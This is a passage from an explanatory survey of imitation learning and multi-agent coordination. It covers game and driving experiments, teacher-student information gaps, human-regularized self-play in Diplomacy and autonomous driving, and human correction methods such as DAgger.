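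Before the fine-tuning, the blueprint was a clear hidden confounder. It determined both the builder's actions and which actions were correct, but the network had no access to it. The network could infer some of the blueprint from the blocks already in place, and it acted only when it could predict the builder's next action with fairly high confidence. Such an assistant rarely acts, and when it does, it tends to do what the builder was about to do anyway. A builder working on the left wall would probably prefer the assistant to start on the right one.

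The researchers compared this imitator with an assistant that plans. The planner's network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the user will do next. During training, the planner uses these predictions to try out different sequences of actions before choosing one. A correct block is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs 1 point, so if the planner thinks a block is right with probability p, placing it is worth on average

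p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

It should therefore place the block whenever p is above one half and it has no better action available, even if it doesn't know the whole plan.

In simulated tests, a builder working alone needed 245 actions on average, compared with 241 with the fine-tuned imitator and 179 with the planner. The imitator built 2.9% of the house and the planner 26%. Real users rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, the planner's at 3.1 and an expert human assistant's at 4.0. Users particularly liked how the planner handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the user broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

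The fine-tuned imitator likely did so badly because it had only about nine sessions from which to learn how to assist. The missing blueprint can't explain the result, because the human assistant it copied hadn't seen the blueprint either. In training, the planner had practiced in many simulated sessions and was told the correct house afterward. The experiment therefore shows that practice worked much better than a few demonstrations, but not how an imitator would do after learning from thousands of hours of good assistance.

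Practice didn't always help, either. A standard reward-based method built at most 7% of the house, while the planner built 27% in the same test. The noisy rewards had mostly taught the standard method that placing blocks was risky. The planner did just as well when the researchers turned off its planning after training, so its advantage came from what it had learned, not from extra calculation while helping.

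The clone of the builders had the same weakness as the Hanabi clone. It predicted people's actions better than most of the other models, but after working alone for ten minutes it had built only 41% of the house, compared with 80% for people. Adding planning to the clone, a technique also used in the board game Diplomacy, raised its share to 75%.

### An experiment on the viewpoint alone

These experiments do not show that agents trained by reward make better partners than imitators. Self-play agents did worse than a clone in the 2019 kitchen experiments because they lacked ordinary human habits, and the standard reward-based assistant in Minecraft hardly helped. The Hanabi and Counter-Strike imitators learned conventions that nobody had programmed into them.

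It's also hard to say how much a one-player view harmed any of the imitators, because none of these studies varied the viewpoint alone. The small Hanabi clone had one player's view and played badly, while the later Counter-Strike model had everyone's positions and moved fairly well, but they also differed in game, amount of data, partners and scoring. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in research toward general agents that play many games. This shift has made the question more important, because several of these agents learn from one player's screen.

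A direct test would use a team game whose server records every player. Researchers would train two imitators on the same rounds, with the same network and amount of training. One would see only the player's own screen, and the other would also receive the teammates' positions, health and line of sight. A third would receive teammate data from an unrelated round, to check that the extra input doesn't help just by changing how the network trains. Each imitator would play with the same human partners and take the partner-change test. Datasets of a whole team's synchronized screens, such as X-Ego, could supply some of the material.

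Suppose the imitator with the extra data does better. This wouldn't prove that the player's own screen lacked the necessary information, because the extra data might only make a visible cue easier to learn. If Ben's health is a number in the input, the network doesn't have to find the red outline around him. In the notation used earlier, with A for Ana's action, V for the teammates' data and O for everything Ana has observed, a demonstrator who acts only on her own observations has

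I(A; V | O) = 0

An ideal learner that received all of O would then gain nothing from V, but a real one might. If Ana could also hear Ben but the log left out his voice, V could help even an ideal learner infer what he had probably told her.

To separate these two effects, researchers could record half of the matches with voice chat and half without sound, and leave sound out of all the training data. Suppose the extra data raises the share of successful crossings from 50% to 70% for imitators trained on the voice-chat matches, and from 55% to 60% for those trained on the silent ones. About 5 points of the 20-point gain would then come from making visible cues easier to learn, and the other 15 from replacing information that the players had heard. This is only an estimate, since people who can't hear each other probably look at each other more.

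Repeating the experiment with different amounts of data would help test whether the gap between the two imitators comes from neglect or missing information. More data should narrow the gap only if the cause is neglect.

The test would need only about 390 independent rounds per imitator to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Durst and colleagues ran 1,430 different rounds for each of their bots. Rounds with human partners take far more effort, though, and researchers would have to train each imitator several times to rule out luck.

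Some rounds should include a partner who runs too early, stays behind or takes all the ammunition. Both imitators might fail in those rounds, even if one can see everything its partner does, because seeing more of ordinary matches doesn't show how Ana would have responded to such a partner.

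## Adding the other participants' views

Recording Ben as well as Ana is the most direct way to fill the gaps in her log. His screen and inputs would supply two of the three entries missing from each step, and the game server could supply the third, the full state. However, an imitator that plays with a human Ben normally has only its own view and can't see his screen, so his half of the record can help only during training.

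### Ten screens from one match

In *X-Ego*, Wang, Hans and Ustun (2025) collected 124 hours of video from 45 Counter-Strike 2 matches between highly ranked players, all on one map. They downloaded replay files, which the game can play back from any player's view, and recorded all ten players for as long as each was alive. The views are synchronized and come with the players' positions and actions. The total counts each player's video separately. The matches have 1,011 rounds and players survive for 44 seconds on average, so the collection covers about 12 hours of play, recorded from ten views.

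The researchers then tested how much one player's view reveals about the others. From a five-second clip of one screen, a model had to predict whether each of the map's 23 named areas contained a teammate. Its answer counted as correct only if all 23 predictions were right. Four existing image and video networks turned the clips into lists of numbers. Their parameters stayed fixed, and only a small network on top of them learned the task.

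Wang and colleagues added a second training goal, cross-ego contrastive learning, to improve the results. It makes the lists of numbers for two clips more alike if the clips show teammates at the same moment, and less alike otherwise. For example, a flash grenade can turn several teammates' screens white at once. A model trained to match those screens may infer from a single white screen that teammates are nearby. The table shows the percentage of clips with a fully correct answer.

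| Frozen network | Teammates | Teammates, views aligned | Enemies | Enemies, views aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 14.6 |
| ViViT | 17.0 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 12.9 |
| VideoMAE | 12.9 | 14.3 | 12.6 | 13.0 |
| SigLIP | 17.7 | 17.9 | 11.0 | 13.5 |

Alignment added one percentage point on average for teammates and slightly less for enemies. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. SigLIP did worse at finding teammates on a measure that gives partial credit. Alignment helped most when the model had one or two players' views. It no longer helped when the model had all five, presumably because the views then showed directly what the model would otherwise have had to infer.

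The low scores are partly due to the strict scoring. Only about 10% of the individual marks were wrong, or two to three of the 23 areas per clip. But a model that marked every area as empty would get at most four wrong, or 17%.

The researchers also covered the top left corner of every frame, where the game draws a small map that can show the other players' positions. Without the cover, the task would have been mostly map reading. The networks could work out little about the positions from the rest of the picture, but the players could see the map, so the scores aren't evidence that one player's screen lacks the teammates' positions. An imitator trained on uncovered frames could read the positions off the map if it stayed legible after the frames were shrunk.

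None of this work tests whether an agent that can locate its teammates also plays better with them. *Egocentric Team AI* (Hans, Wang and Ustun, 2026) proposes testing this by adding the alignment goal to agents that learn from rewards in a team version of the shooter Doom.

### Learning every participant's part

Other participants can also serve as extra demonstrators. *Learning from All Vehicles* (2022) trained a driving policy on the paths of both the recording car and the cars around it. If Ana never cuts in front of anyone but ten drivers near her do, her recording contains ten examples of cutting in. However, the learner has no camera footage from the other cars, so it has to reconstruct their situations from what Ana's car observed. If Ben brakes for a child whom his van hides from Ana's camera, the reconstruction will include his braking but not the child. Because the method adds demonstrators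 without adding their views, each new demonstrator brings more hidden confounders.

A recording of the whole team lets a learner use what each member actually saw. Seo and Unhelkar (2025), in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, describe workers who look after two conveyor belts but can see only their immediate surroundings, so they may all gather at one belt and leave the other unattended. The paper's method, DTIL, learns a separate policy for each member from that member's observations and actions. It assumes that everyone is always working on some subtask, such as tending one of the belts, and infers which subtask from what they do. It also runs the learned policies during training and adjusts them until they behave as the demonstrators did in the situations the policies reach.

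The researchers tested DTIL on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II with five units on each side, using 50 recordings of a reward-trained team. The table shows how often the learned teams won in two versions of the game.

| Team | Protoss units | Terran units |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 55% | 60% |
| Behavior cloning | 17% | 7% |
| MA-GAIL, which uses teammates' information during training | 27% | 27% |
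| Each member learned separately, without subtasks | 47% | 47% |
| DTIL | 47% | 47% |

The most successful methods used only each member's own record, so the one-player view can't have been the main problem with cloning here. MA-GAIL had more information during training but won less often. However, it uses a different learning algorithm, so its lower win rate doesn't prove that the extra information was useless.

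Recording what the members intended helped DTIL in some tasks. In a task with two jobs to divide among the members, it scored 16.8 without labels and 21.6 when a fifth of the demonstrations had labels for each member's subtask. The demonstrators scored 24.1. The labels also raised DTIL's score to the demonstrators' level in a moving task, but they made little difference in a third task and slightly lowered the score in a fourth. The demonstrators were programs, so their subtasks were known exactly. With people, someone would have to ask them, since a screen recording doesn't contain their intentions.

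### Working out who did what

A recording of several players can also show which of them caused a change. Suppose Ana and Ben are digging at the same wall in Minecraft. Each digs half of the time, independently of the other, and a block breaks whenever at least one of them is digging. If a model receives only Ana's inputs, blocks in its data always break when she digs and break half of the time when she doesn't, as though they sometimes broke on their own. A model that also receives Ben's inputs can learn that blocks break only when someone digs.

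A world model predicts what players will see next from what they have seen and done. Developers build world models partly so that agents can practice inside them. In *Solaris*, Savva, Michel and colleagues (2026) trained one for two Minecraft players on about 88 hours of recordings per player, in which scripted bots built, mined and fought together. The network combines each player's inputs with that player's frames, labels the result with the player's identity, and passes information between the two views.

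The researchers compared Solaris with a simpler design that stacks both players' frames as layers of one picture, and with a version of Solaris that skipped the earlier training on single-player data. They used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to check whether the generated videos were correct. The table shows the percentage rated correct.

| Test | Stacked frames | Solaris without single-player stage | Solaris |
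|---|---|---|---|
| One player moves, the other watches | 77 | 69 | 68 |
| One player turns away and back, the other keeps watching | 53 | 29 | 63 |
| Both turn away and back | 38 | 19 | 38 |
| One player builds, the other should see the structure | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Both turn, and their views should match or differ | 50 | 50 | 71 |

The building test is the closest to the wall example, because one player's inputs have to change the other player's picture. Only Solaris ever passed it, and even Solaris usually failed. In the last test, the other two models did no better than guessing, which would give about 50%, so they had apparently learned nothing about how the views fit together.

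Solaris did much better when one player kept watching than when both looked away. The second view may have helped it keep track of where everyone was, but a stricter scoring rule when both look away could alone explain the difference. A video of both players turning away passes only if each sees the other again afterwards. If each player's view had an independent 62.5% chance of being right, both would be right 39% of the time.

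The single-player stage used over 2,000 hours of people playing alone, and leaving it out lowered the results in four of the five tests. A multiplayer model can evidently learn much of what it needs from one-player recordings. But Solaris doesn't keep the shared world consistent once the players are out of each other's sight, and their surroundings begin to diverge. This matters for Ana and Ben because they spend much of a match in different rooms.

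*MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger world model for Rocket League, a football game played with cars. The model predicts the screens of all four players in a two-against-two match from everyone's past frames and key presses. The screens and inputs always come in the same order, which lets the network learn whose keys move which car. Every predicted screen can depend on all four players' inputs.

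A version that modeled only one player's screen often lost track of cars that had been off screen for too long. The four-player model largely avoided this because other players' screens could still show the car.

During training, the researchers sometimes withheld a player's inputs, so the model had to predict what that player would do. As a result, it can drive any car that nobody is controlling, and those cars keep competing for the ball. Hu and colleagues say that the model emulates a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want. A simpler explanation may be that the model learned only how one bot, Nexto, plays, since copies of it drove every car in the 10,000 hours of training matches.

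### Does a multiplayer model predict better?

*MIRA* seems to give two answers on whether adding the other players' views helps. Its introduction reports that multiplayer models substantially outperform single-player ones. But in an experiment with a fixed training budget, the single-player model produced the most realistic picture of one player's view, and a multiplayer model trained from scratch failed badly.

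The training budget explains much of the difference. Hu and colleagues allowed each model 1.6 million clips, each showing one player's view. A multiplayer model uses four clips for every moment it trains on, so it trained on about a quarter as many moments and made about 25,000 updates instead of 100,000. Its task was also harder because it had to learn how the four views fit together.

With twice the budget, the multiplayer model trained adequately from scratch. It scored 9.9 on a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better. Using the first quarter of the budget for single-player training improved the score to 9.4, which was better than either single-player or multiplayer training alone. So the extra views help, but only after enough training for the model to learn to use them, and the gain at this budget looks smaller than the introduction suggests.

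Both budgets limited computing rather than the amount of recorded play, and the models drew on the same large collection of matches. A developer therefore can't learn from the experiment whether to record four players for an hour or one player for four hours. The measure also rates how realistic one player's screen looks after four seconds, so a model could score well and still mispredict how a teammate would respond.

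### A teacher that sees too much

Nexto reads the full internal state of the game, including things that aren't on its screen. A one-view imitator trained on its recordings would be copying a demonstrator that had more information than the imitator does. The same mismatch arises with any demonstrator program that has full access, and when developers train a strong player on everyone's views and then have a one-view imitator copy it. Researchers call the player with more information the teacher and the imitator the student. Recording Ben's screen doesn't create this mismatch for Ana's demonstrations, because she still acted on what she saw and heard herself.

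Suppose there are two paths across the yard, and the rifleman is equally likely to be watching either one. Only Ben can see which. A safe crossing is worth 10 points and getting shot is worth 0. The teacher sees Ben's screen, so it takes the safe path and always earns 10. From the student's position, the teacher seems to go left half the time and right half the time for no reason. The student can best copy that behavior by choosing at random, which earns 5 points on average.

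A sensible player with one view would ask Ben. If that player loses 1 point for the time it takes to ask, they earn 9. But the teacher never asks, because it already knows the answer, so the student can't learn to ask from any number of demonstrations. Asking, waiting for a signal and checking on a teammate are useful to people because they can't see everything, so a teacher that sees everything has little reason to demonstrate them.

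Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that the best possible imitator gives each action the teacher's probability for it, averaged over all the states that look the same to the imitator. The imitator can match the teacher exactly if I(A; V | O) is zero, where A is now the teacher's action, V its extra information and O the imitator's observation. In the yard, this quantity is 1 bit, because Ben's screen settles a choice between two equally likely paths.

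*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the same quantity is the loss that remains after a student has learned everything it can. The teacher is a language model that has been given reference material, and the student has to work without it. Continuing from failed attempts at a problem, a small model reached the right answer in 77% of cases with the reference, 37% without it, and 32% with an unrelated reference, so the advantage came from what the reference contained. The analysis predicts that copying the teacher at such points can make the student less certain. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) warns that copying the teacher can also teach shortcuts in place of step-by-step reasoning.

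### Ways to close the gap

The usual remedy is to let the student practice for rewards after it has copied the teacher. Weihs and colleagues describe a game in which this makes things worse. The player chooses among four doors. One always gives 1 point but opens only with a code, which the player has to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2 points, and their order changes every time. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and goes straight to it. A student that copies the teacher picks one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It would do better to learn the code, but it first has to unlearn the habit of trying the other doors and then find the code by chance, which will practically never happen if the code is long.

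Their own method, ADVISOR, decides moment by moment whether to copy or to practice. A second network tries to predict the teacher's action from what the student can see. The training loss is then

w × (loss for differing from the teacher) + (1 − w) × (loss based on rewards)

where w is close to 1 if the second network reproduces the teacher's choice well and close to 0 if it can't. In the yard, the student would copy how the teacher runs and takes cover but would work out by trial what to do before choosing a path. It could then discover that asking pays. ADVISOR did better than pure imitation, pure practice and fixed combinations of the two on a set of tasks that included one where several agents with limited sight had to cooperate.

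Another approach changes the teacher by removing the information that the student won't have. Developers can do this themselves, but they need to know in advance what that information is. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) automates this step. Two networks translate the teacher's and the student's observations into a common set of numbers. Training makes the two translations match for the same moment and differ for different moments, so the numbers mostly retain what both can see. The teacher then learns to act from those numbers alone.

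In one of Mammadov and colleagues' examples, the teacher can see every neighboring square of a grid, while the student sees only the three squares in front of it. An ordinary teacher never needs to turn around, but one limited to the shared information has a reason to turn and look, and the student can copy that behavior. Mammadov and colleagues had to keep the search for rewards from changing the translation, because such changes brought the teacher's private information back in. They report a much smaller gap between teacher and student across several simulated tasks. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a method that also hides private information from the teacher and outperformed strong baselines in two environments.

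These methods need a teacher that developers can retrain. With a log of human play, developers can only limit what the next demonstrators see, as Pearce and Zhu did when their player muted the game and covered the radar. Weihs and colleagues found in a grid world that students learned better policies from teachers whose field of view was closer to the students'. Ana's log therefore has one advantage over an expert program's, even if the program plays better, because apart from what she heard and remembered, she had no more information than an imitator in her place would have.

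### Conversations on record

Unlike a one-sided recording, a transcript of a conversation contains both people's words. If Ana and Ben exchange text messages, the transcript is also close to a full record of what each observed of the other. But it leaves out what they wanted, knew and believed.

Suppose Ana is selling her bicycle and Ben offers $70. Across many similar conversations, half of the sellers privately need at least $80 and refuse, while the rest would take $50 and accept. If the earlier messages are the same, an imitator trained on the transcripts will accept half of the time, even when it is selling for someone who needs at least $80. More transcripts wouldn't help, because the seller's minimum is a hidden confounder that they don't record.

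The remedy is to record each person's goal before the conversation and give it to the imitator playing that person. Inferring the goal from the end of the transcript is less reliable. A seller who accepts $70 must have had a minimum of $70 or less, but a seller who refuses $70 may have had the same minimum and been bluffing.

Developers can also have language models write the conversations, and will know both sides' goals because they assigned them. But if one model writes both parts knowing both goals, it is another all-seeing teacher. The Ben it writes can offer exactly $50 without asking any questions, and a student that learned to negotiate from him would never learn to find out what the seller needs. If two separate models wrote the parts, each with only its own side's information, neither would start out knowing the other's goal, and each would have a reason to ask, hint and guess,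 as people do.

### Acts that nobody recorded

In the narrow street, a second camera inside Ben's car could show whether he keeps his foot over the brake until he sees Ana slow. If he does, he is probably prepared to stop, which favors the theory that he responds to her. But the camera would still record only meetings in which Ana slowed down, so it wouldn't show whether he would brake in time if she didn't.

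*MIRA* had four views of every moment but still made mistakes where its recordings lacked variety. Nexto opens almost every match by boosting toward the ball, and the model sometimes boosts a person's car at the start even if the person is holding back. In about 40 minutes of human play, the researchers counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that nobody had commanded. If everyone leaves the ball alone, it also tends to start rolling toward a goal, because play rarely stops in the training matches.

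Hu and colleagues collected matches that could fill some of these gaps. In the last five days of recording, they gave each player a 50% chance of being disrupted. A disrupted player pressed either nothing or random keys for parts of the match, while the undisrupted players played as usual. Of the 99,408 matches in the full collection, 16,425 contain at least one disrupted player. The researchers released these matches but didn't train their models on them.

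These matches show how Nexto responds when a teammate stops or drives at random, which extra views of normal play can't. They also make it easier to tell who caused what. If Ana and Ben always dug at the same time, even a record of both players' keys wouldn't show whose digging broke the wall, but it soon would if they pressed keys at random.

But freezing and pressing random keys are only two of the things a bad teammate might do, and a person may not respond to them the way Nexto does.

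## Practice with partners and questions to the demonstrator

The imitator has to learn how Ben reacts if it sprints before he has fired, and how Ana would respond in its place if he cheated it. Filming ordinary matches with more cameras won't show either response. Developers can instead create these situations by letting the imitator practice with partners who react to it, or by having a person take over when it goes wrong.

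### Practice that stays close to the clone

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to raise its reward. In self-play, its partners are copies of itself, which react to everything it does and improve as it improves. But the copies have no reason to adopt people's habits. For example, they do equally well whether they all drive on the left or all drive on the right.

Human-regularized reinforcement learning adds a pull toward human habits. Developers first train a clone on human recordings and freeze its policy, τ. A new agent with policy π then practices, usually with copies of itself, and training raises this quantity:

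expected reward − λ D_KL(π ‖ τ)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the agent's choices depart from the clone's, and the number λ sets how much that departure costs. If the other players' policies stay fixed for a moment, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the reward the agent can expect after action a. As the other players learn, Q changes, so training repeats the calculation many times.

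Suppose the clone slows down 95% of the time in the narrow street and keeps going 5% of the time. If both actions earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel out and the agent copies the clone's percentages, so the human convention survives practice. If Ben is already in the gap, though, keeping going earns 20 points less than slowing. With λ at 5, the chance of keeping going falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 1,000, so practice nearly removes the clone's mistake.

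### Diplomacy

Researchers developed the method largely on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and a player can order a unit to support someone else's attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal cooperation through their moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced the penalty to this game under the name piKL. With a suitable λ, its agent predicted people's moves as accurately as the clone did and scored much higher.

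In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined piKL with self-play and entered the resulting agents, called Diplodocus, in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Seven equally good players would each average a score of about 14%.

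| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull toward the clone | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against clones of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where one side's gain is the other's loss and cooperation is pointless. With seven players, an agent needs allies, but DORA had learned to cooperate only with copies of itself.

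Diplodocus learned to respond well to people without copying them closely. During planning, it assumed that the other players had various values of λ, so that some stayed close to human habits and others mostly pursued points. It chose its own moves with a very small λ. The margins of error in the tournament are too wide to separate Diplodocus from BRBot, but in games among computer players the two Diplodocus agents clearly outscored BRBot, with 28% to 29% against 18%. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

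### Driving logs plus practice

Meta's Cicero (2022) added a language model so it could play Diplomacy with negotiation. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, cite Cicero among the systems that led them to try the same kind of penalty for driving.

An earlier driving project, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), added reward to imitation but did not add partners who react. It used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco to train an agent to maximize its reward plus λ times the log-probability it gave to the recorded drivers' actions. The simple reward penalized the car for coming within a meter of another vehicle or the road's edge. Imitation alone already worked well in easy scenes, but in the most difficult ones the agent crashed or left the road over 38% less often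 than agents trained only by imitation. Because the simulation used log replay, in which other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, the agent could learn where its own steering errors led but not how other drivers would respond to them.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky let every car in the scene learn. They trained a clone on 30 minutes of recordings, taken only from the car that carried the sensors, and used it as the anchor for self-play. The only reward was one point for reaching the destination. The table shows the results in 10,000 new scenes.

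| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions with replayed people | Reached the goal among replayed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

Agents trained with plain self-play looked safe when driving with copies of themselves, but they collided three times as often when the other cars replayed recorded human driving. The penalty halved the collision rate with replayed traffic. It also brought the cars' paths about 60% closer to those of the recorded drivers, and they arrived almost as often. The paper's headline collision rate of 3% is for copies driving together in their training scenes. Averages also obscure the interactions between drivers, which matter most here, because over 70% of the recorded paths never crossed another driver's. In training scenes where paths did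 cross, plain self-play agents collided with replayed traffic 40% to 65% of the time, while the penalized agent's rate stayed nearly level.

*TerraZero* (2026) objects that such a penalty keeps an agent close to the logs and stops it from exploring beyond them. The penalty is meant to do this, but it is weak enough that practice can still correct some of the drivers' recorded faults. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the recorded steering and acceleration, which they had to estimate from the cars' positions, the cars left the road more than 12% of the time. Agents trained with the penalty left the road 2% to 4% of the time.

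Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the experiment with far more practice, about 63 years of simulated driving. They counted only collisions the tested car caused. Among replayed recordings of people, the car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes with plain self-play, 1.6% with the strongest imitation system, which was trained on 52 days of driving, and 0.7% with self-play anchored to 30 minutes of driving. Anchored self-play also led to milder collisions. With a three-hour anchor, 2% of collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for plain self-play.

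In the researchers' videos, the anchored cars appeared to keep longer distances, cut in less and yield at junctions. They were not the most human-like, but a car can move more like a person and still crash more often. On Waymo's test of realistic movement, the imitation system scored 0.755, the anchored agent 0.725 and plain self-play 0.680.

This is encouraging for one-sided recordings, because the anchor again came only from the recording car's own path, and half an hour of it was enough once practice supplied the other drivers' reactions. But the agent received its neighbors' positions as numbers, which is easier than finding them in a video. Its rate of at-fault collisions also rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 hardest interactive scenes, although in some of these collisions a replayed car cut in too abruptly for anyone to avoid.

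### Self-play without human recordings

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained one policy without human data, on 1.6 billion kilometers of driving in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy beat the best specialized systems on three benchmarks. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers traced all of them to faulty data or to other road users. In 44,097 scenarios from Waymo's recordings it had 187 collisions, and they considered five of them avoidable.

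The policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents in traffic where every road user was a copy of the same policy and put safety first. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how the policy would do among people.

Gigaflow's copies behaved differently from one another, which may be why the policy coped so well with unfamiliar traffic. The reward had separate terms for reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. Each car received random weights for these terms and could see only its own. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. A car therefore couldn't rely on its neighbors to drive as it did, even though the same network controlled them all.

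The researchers also ran a version of the partner-change test, scripting an oncoming car to either yield or keep going, with everything else the same. The policy turned left only when the other car yielded, a response it learned entirely from practice. On Waymo's realism test, the policy scored 0.62, better than several systems trained on human driving but lower than the scores Cornelisse and colleagues report. The cars in the Cornelisse study had each recorded driver's real destination, so the comparison may be unfair to Gigaflow.

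Later projects suggest that the variety mattered more than the amount of practice. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained self-play drivers for 100 billion steps and tested them among copies of themselves and among vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. More training alone did not close the gap between the results in these two settings, and the paper recommends varying the reward weights as Gigaflow does. In *DriveZero* (2026), letting up to ten other cars share the learner's policy had no consistent advantage over training one car in the same mixed traffic, even with twice as many updates.

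### Strangers on the team

*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a self-play team includes one member the others haven't trained with. In the game, two teams of five fight until one reaches 20 points. Each member of a team has a different role. The Priest, for example, can heal but can't attack, and several roles strengthen or protect only nearby teammates. The first tournament included six teams, each trained with a different method, and three teams that followed written rules.

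The researchers replaced one member of the winning team with the player in the same role from another trained team. They did this for each of the five roles and each of five other teams, which gave 25 substitutes. Each altered team played 1,800 games from the same starting positions as the original. Twenty-four of the 25 substitutes made the team worse by between 0.8 and 7.2 points per game, and with four of them it lost more games than it won.

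The strangers came from lower-ranked teams, so some of the loss may reflect weaker play. But the details point to failed coordination. Within each role, the team did worse with strangers who stood farther from their teammates. The other four players stood almost exactly where they always did, as if the usual teammate were still there. Of the 20 strangers who weren't Priests, 19 received worse healing for the damage they took than the players they had replaced.

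All the teams had trained against a mixture of opponents, including older copies of themselves and rule-following teams, but each player's teammates had always been copies of itself. Facing a range of opponents evidently didn't teach the players to handle different teammates.

The game's lead developer, an expert player, had a similar experience after taking over one role on the winning team. The developer won two of three games but gave the team the lowest possible rating for fluency, trust and predictability, and said that the agents didn't adapt in return when the developer adapted to them. This is one person's opinion after three games, but it matches the kitchen experiment in which people scored well with a plain clone and rated it a poor collaborator.

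### Practice with many partners

The obvious remedy is to practice with many different partners. In the yard example, a sprint succeeds 88.5% of the time with a reliable Ben and 43% of the time with an unreliable one. If both eventually fire, an agent that waits for the flash gets across 95% of the time, but suppose the delay is as bad as a loss of 10 percentage points, so waiting is worth 85%. An agent that practices only with the reliable Ben learns to sprint at once, because 88.5 is more than 85. If it meets the two equally often and can't tell them apart, sprinting at once succeeds 66% of the time on average, so it learns to wait for the flash.

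Early methods trained a population of computer partners and had the agent practice with all of them. In a complicated game, though, people play in too many ways for developers to train a separate partner for each. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, therefore trained a model that can produce new partners. Their method, GAMMA, adds an input z to behavior cloning, a short list of numbers that represents a player's style. One network reads a recorded game and infers z. A second network predicts the player's next action from z and that player's history. To create a practice partner, the researchers draw a random z and let the second network play. A separate agent with policy π then learns by reinforcement learning to maximize

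E_z [V(π, μ_z)]

where μ_z is the partner with style z, V is the pair's expected reward, and E_z is the average over styles. In the terms of the yard, each z puts a different Ben into the environment.

In Overcooked tests with people, GAMMA did better than agents that had practiced with a fixed population or an ordinary clone. Human recordings also produced better practice partners than computer players did, especially in the most complex kitchen, contrary to earlier results. When human games were scarce, the researchers used them to steer the choice of z toward human playing styles. But their recordings contained the full state and both players' actions, so Ana's log alone would not be enough.

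*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) sorts the styles into a few types and trains the agent to respond to each. The agent predicts its partner's next action under every type and gives more weight to the types whose predictions were accurate. It can revise these weights during a game, for example if Ben starts out bold and turns cautious after being hit. CooT, by contrast, learned to adapt to its partners by imitation. The 2025 agent learned only from games between computer players, but it outperformed earlier methods when people played with it online.

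### A person takes over

The demonstrator can also supply the missing responses. In DAgger, a method from 2011, the imitator acts, a person gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and the developers add these answers to the training data and repeat the process. The query algorithms discussed earlier extend this idea to several players and bound the number of questions.

Yue and colleagues used a version that suits fast games. A person watched the trained model play, took control when it got stuck or started acting senselessly, and handed control back once the game was going normally. The researchers trained the model only on the person's actions in these recordings, so it would not learn the errors that led to the corrections. The corrections made up less than 1% of the data.

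When a demonstrator corrects how the imitator behaves around a partner, the partner needs to be able to react. Suppose the imitator fails to slow down in the narrow street and Ana takes the wheel. If Ben's car is only replaying a recorded drive, it keeps going and she has to swerve onto the pavement. The imitator then learns to swerve, although the real Ben might have stopped, and Ana might have waved her thanks and driven through. If Ben can react, the recording of the correction includes both his response to the imitator's mistake and Ana's response to him.

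Taking control has an advantage here over answering questions, because Ben then reacts to what Ana does. If she only reports what she would have done, the imitator's action still goes ahead and Ben reacts to that.

The supervisor also has to notice the failure. An imitator walking into a wall is easy to spot, but one that runs smoothly past a wounded teammate looks fine to someone watching for stuck characters. Such failures may be rare, too. If the imitator abandons a teammate once in 50 ten-minute matches, the supervisor has to watch for more than eight hours to collect one correction. Asking a teammate to get shot on purpose, run early or take all the ammunition would produce chances for correction much faster, as long as the teammate then behaves naturally.

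A program can answer more of a learner's questions than a person can. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines DAgger with self-play to train a driver that works from images, which takes far less simulated experience than reinforcement learning directly on images. The learner makes its mistakes in traffic that reacts to it, but the corrections come from a program rather than a person.

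### Partners made from the same logs

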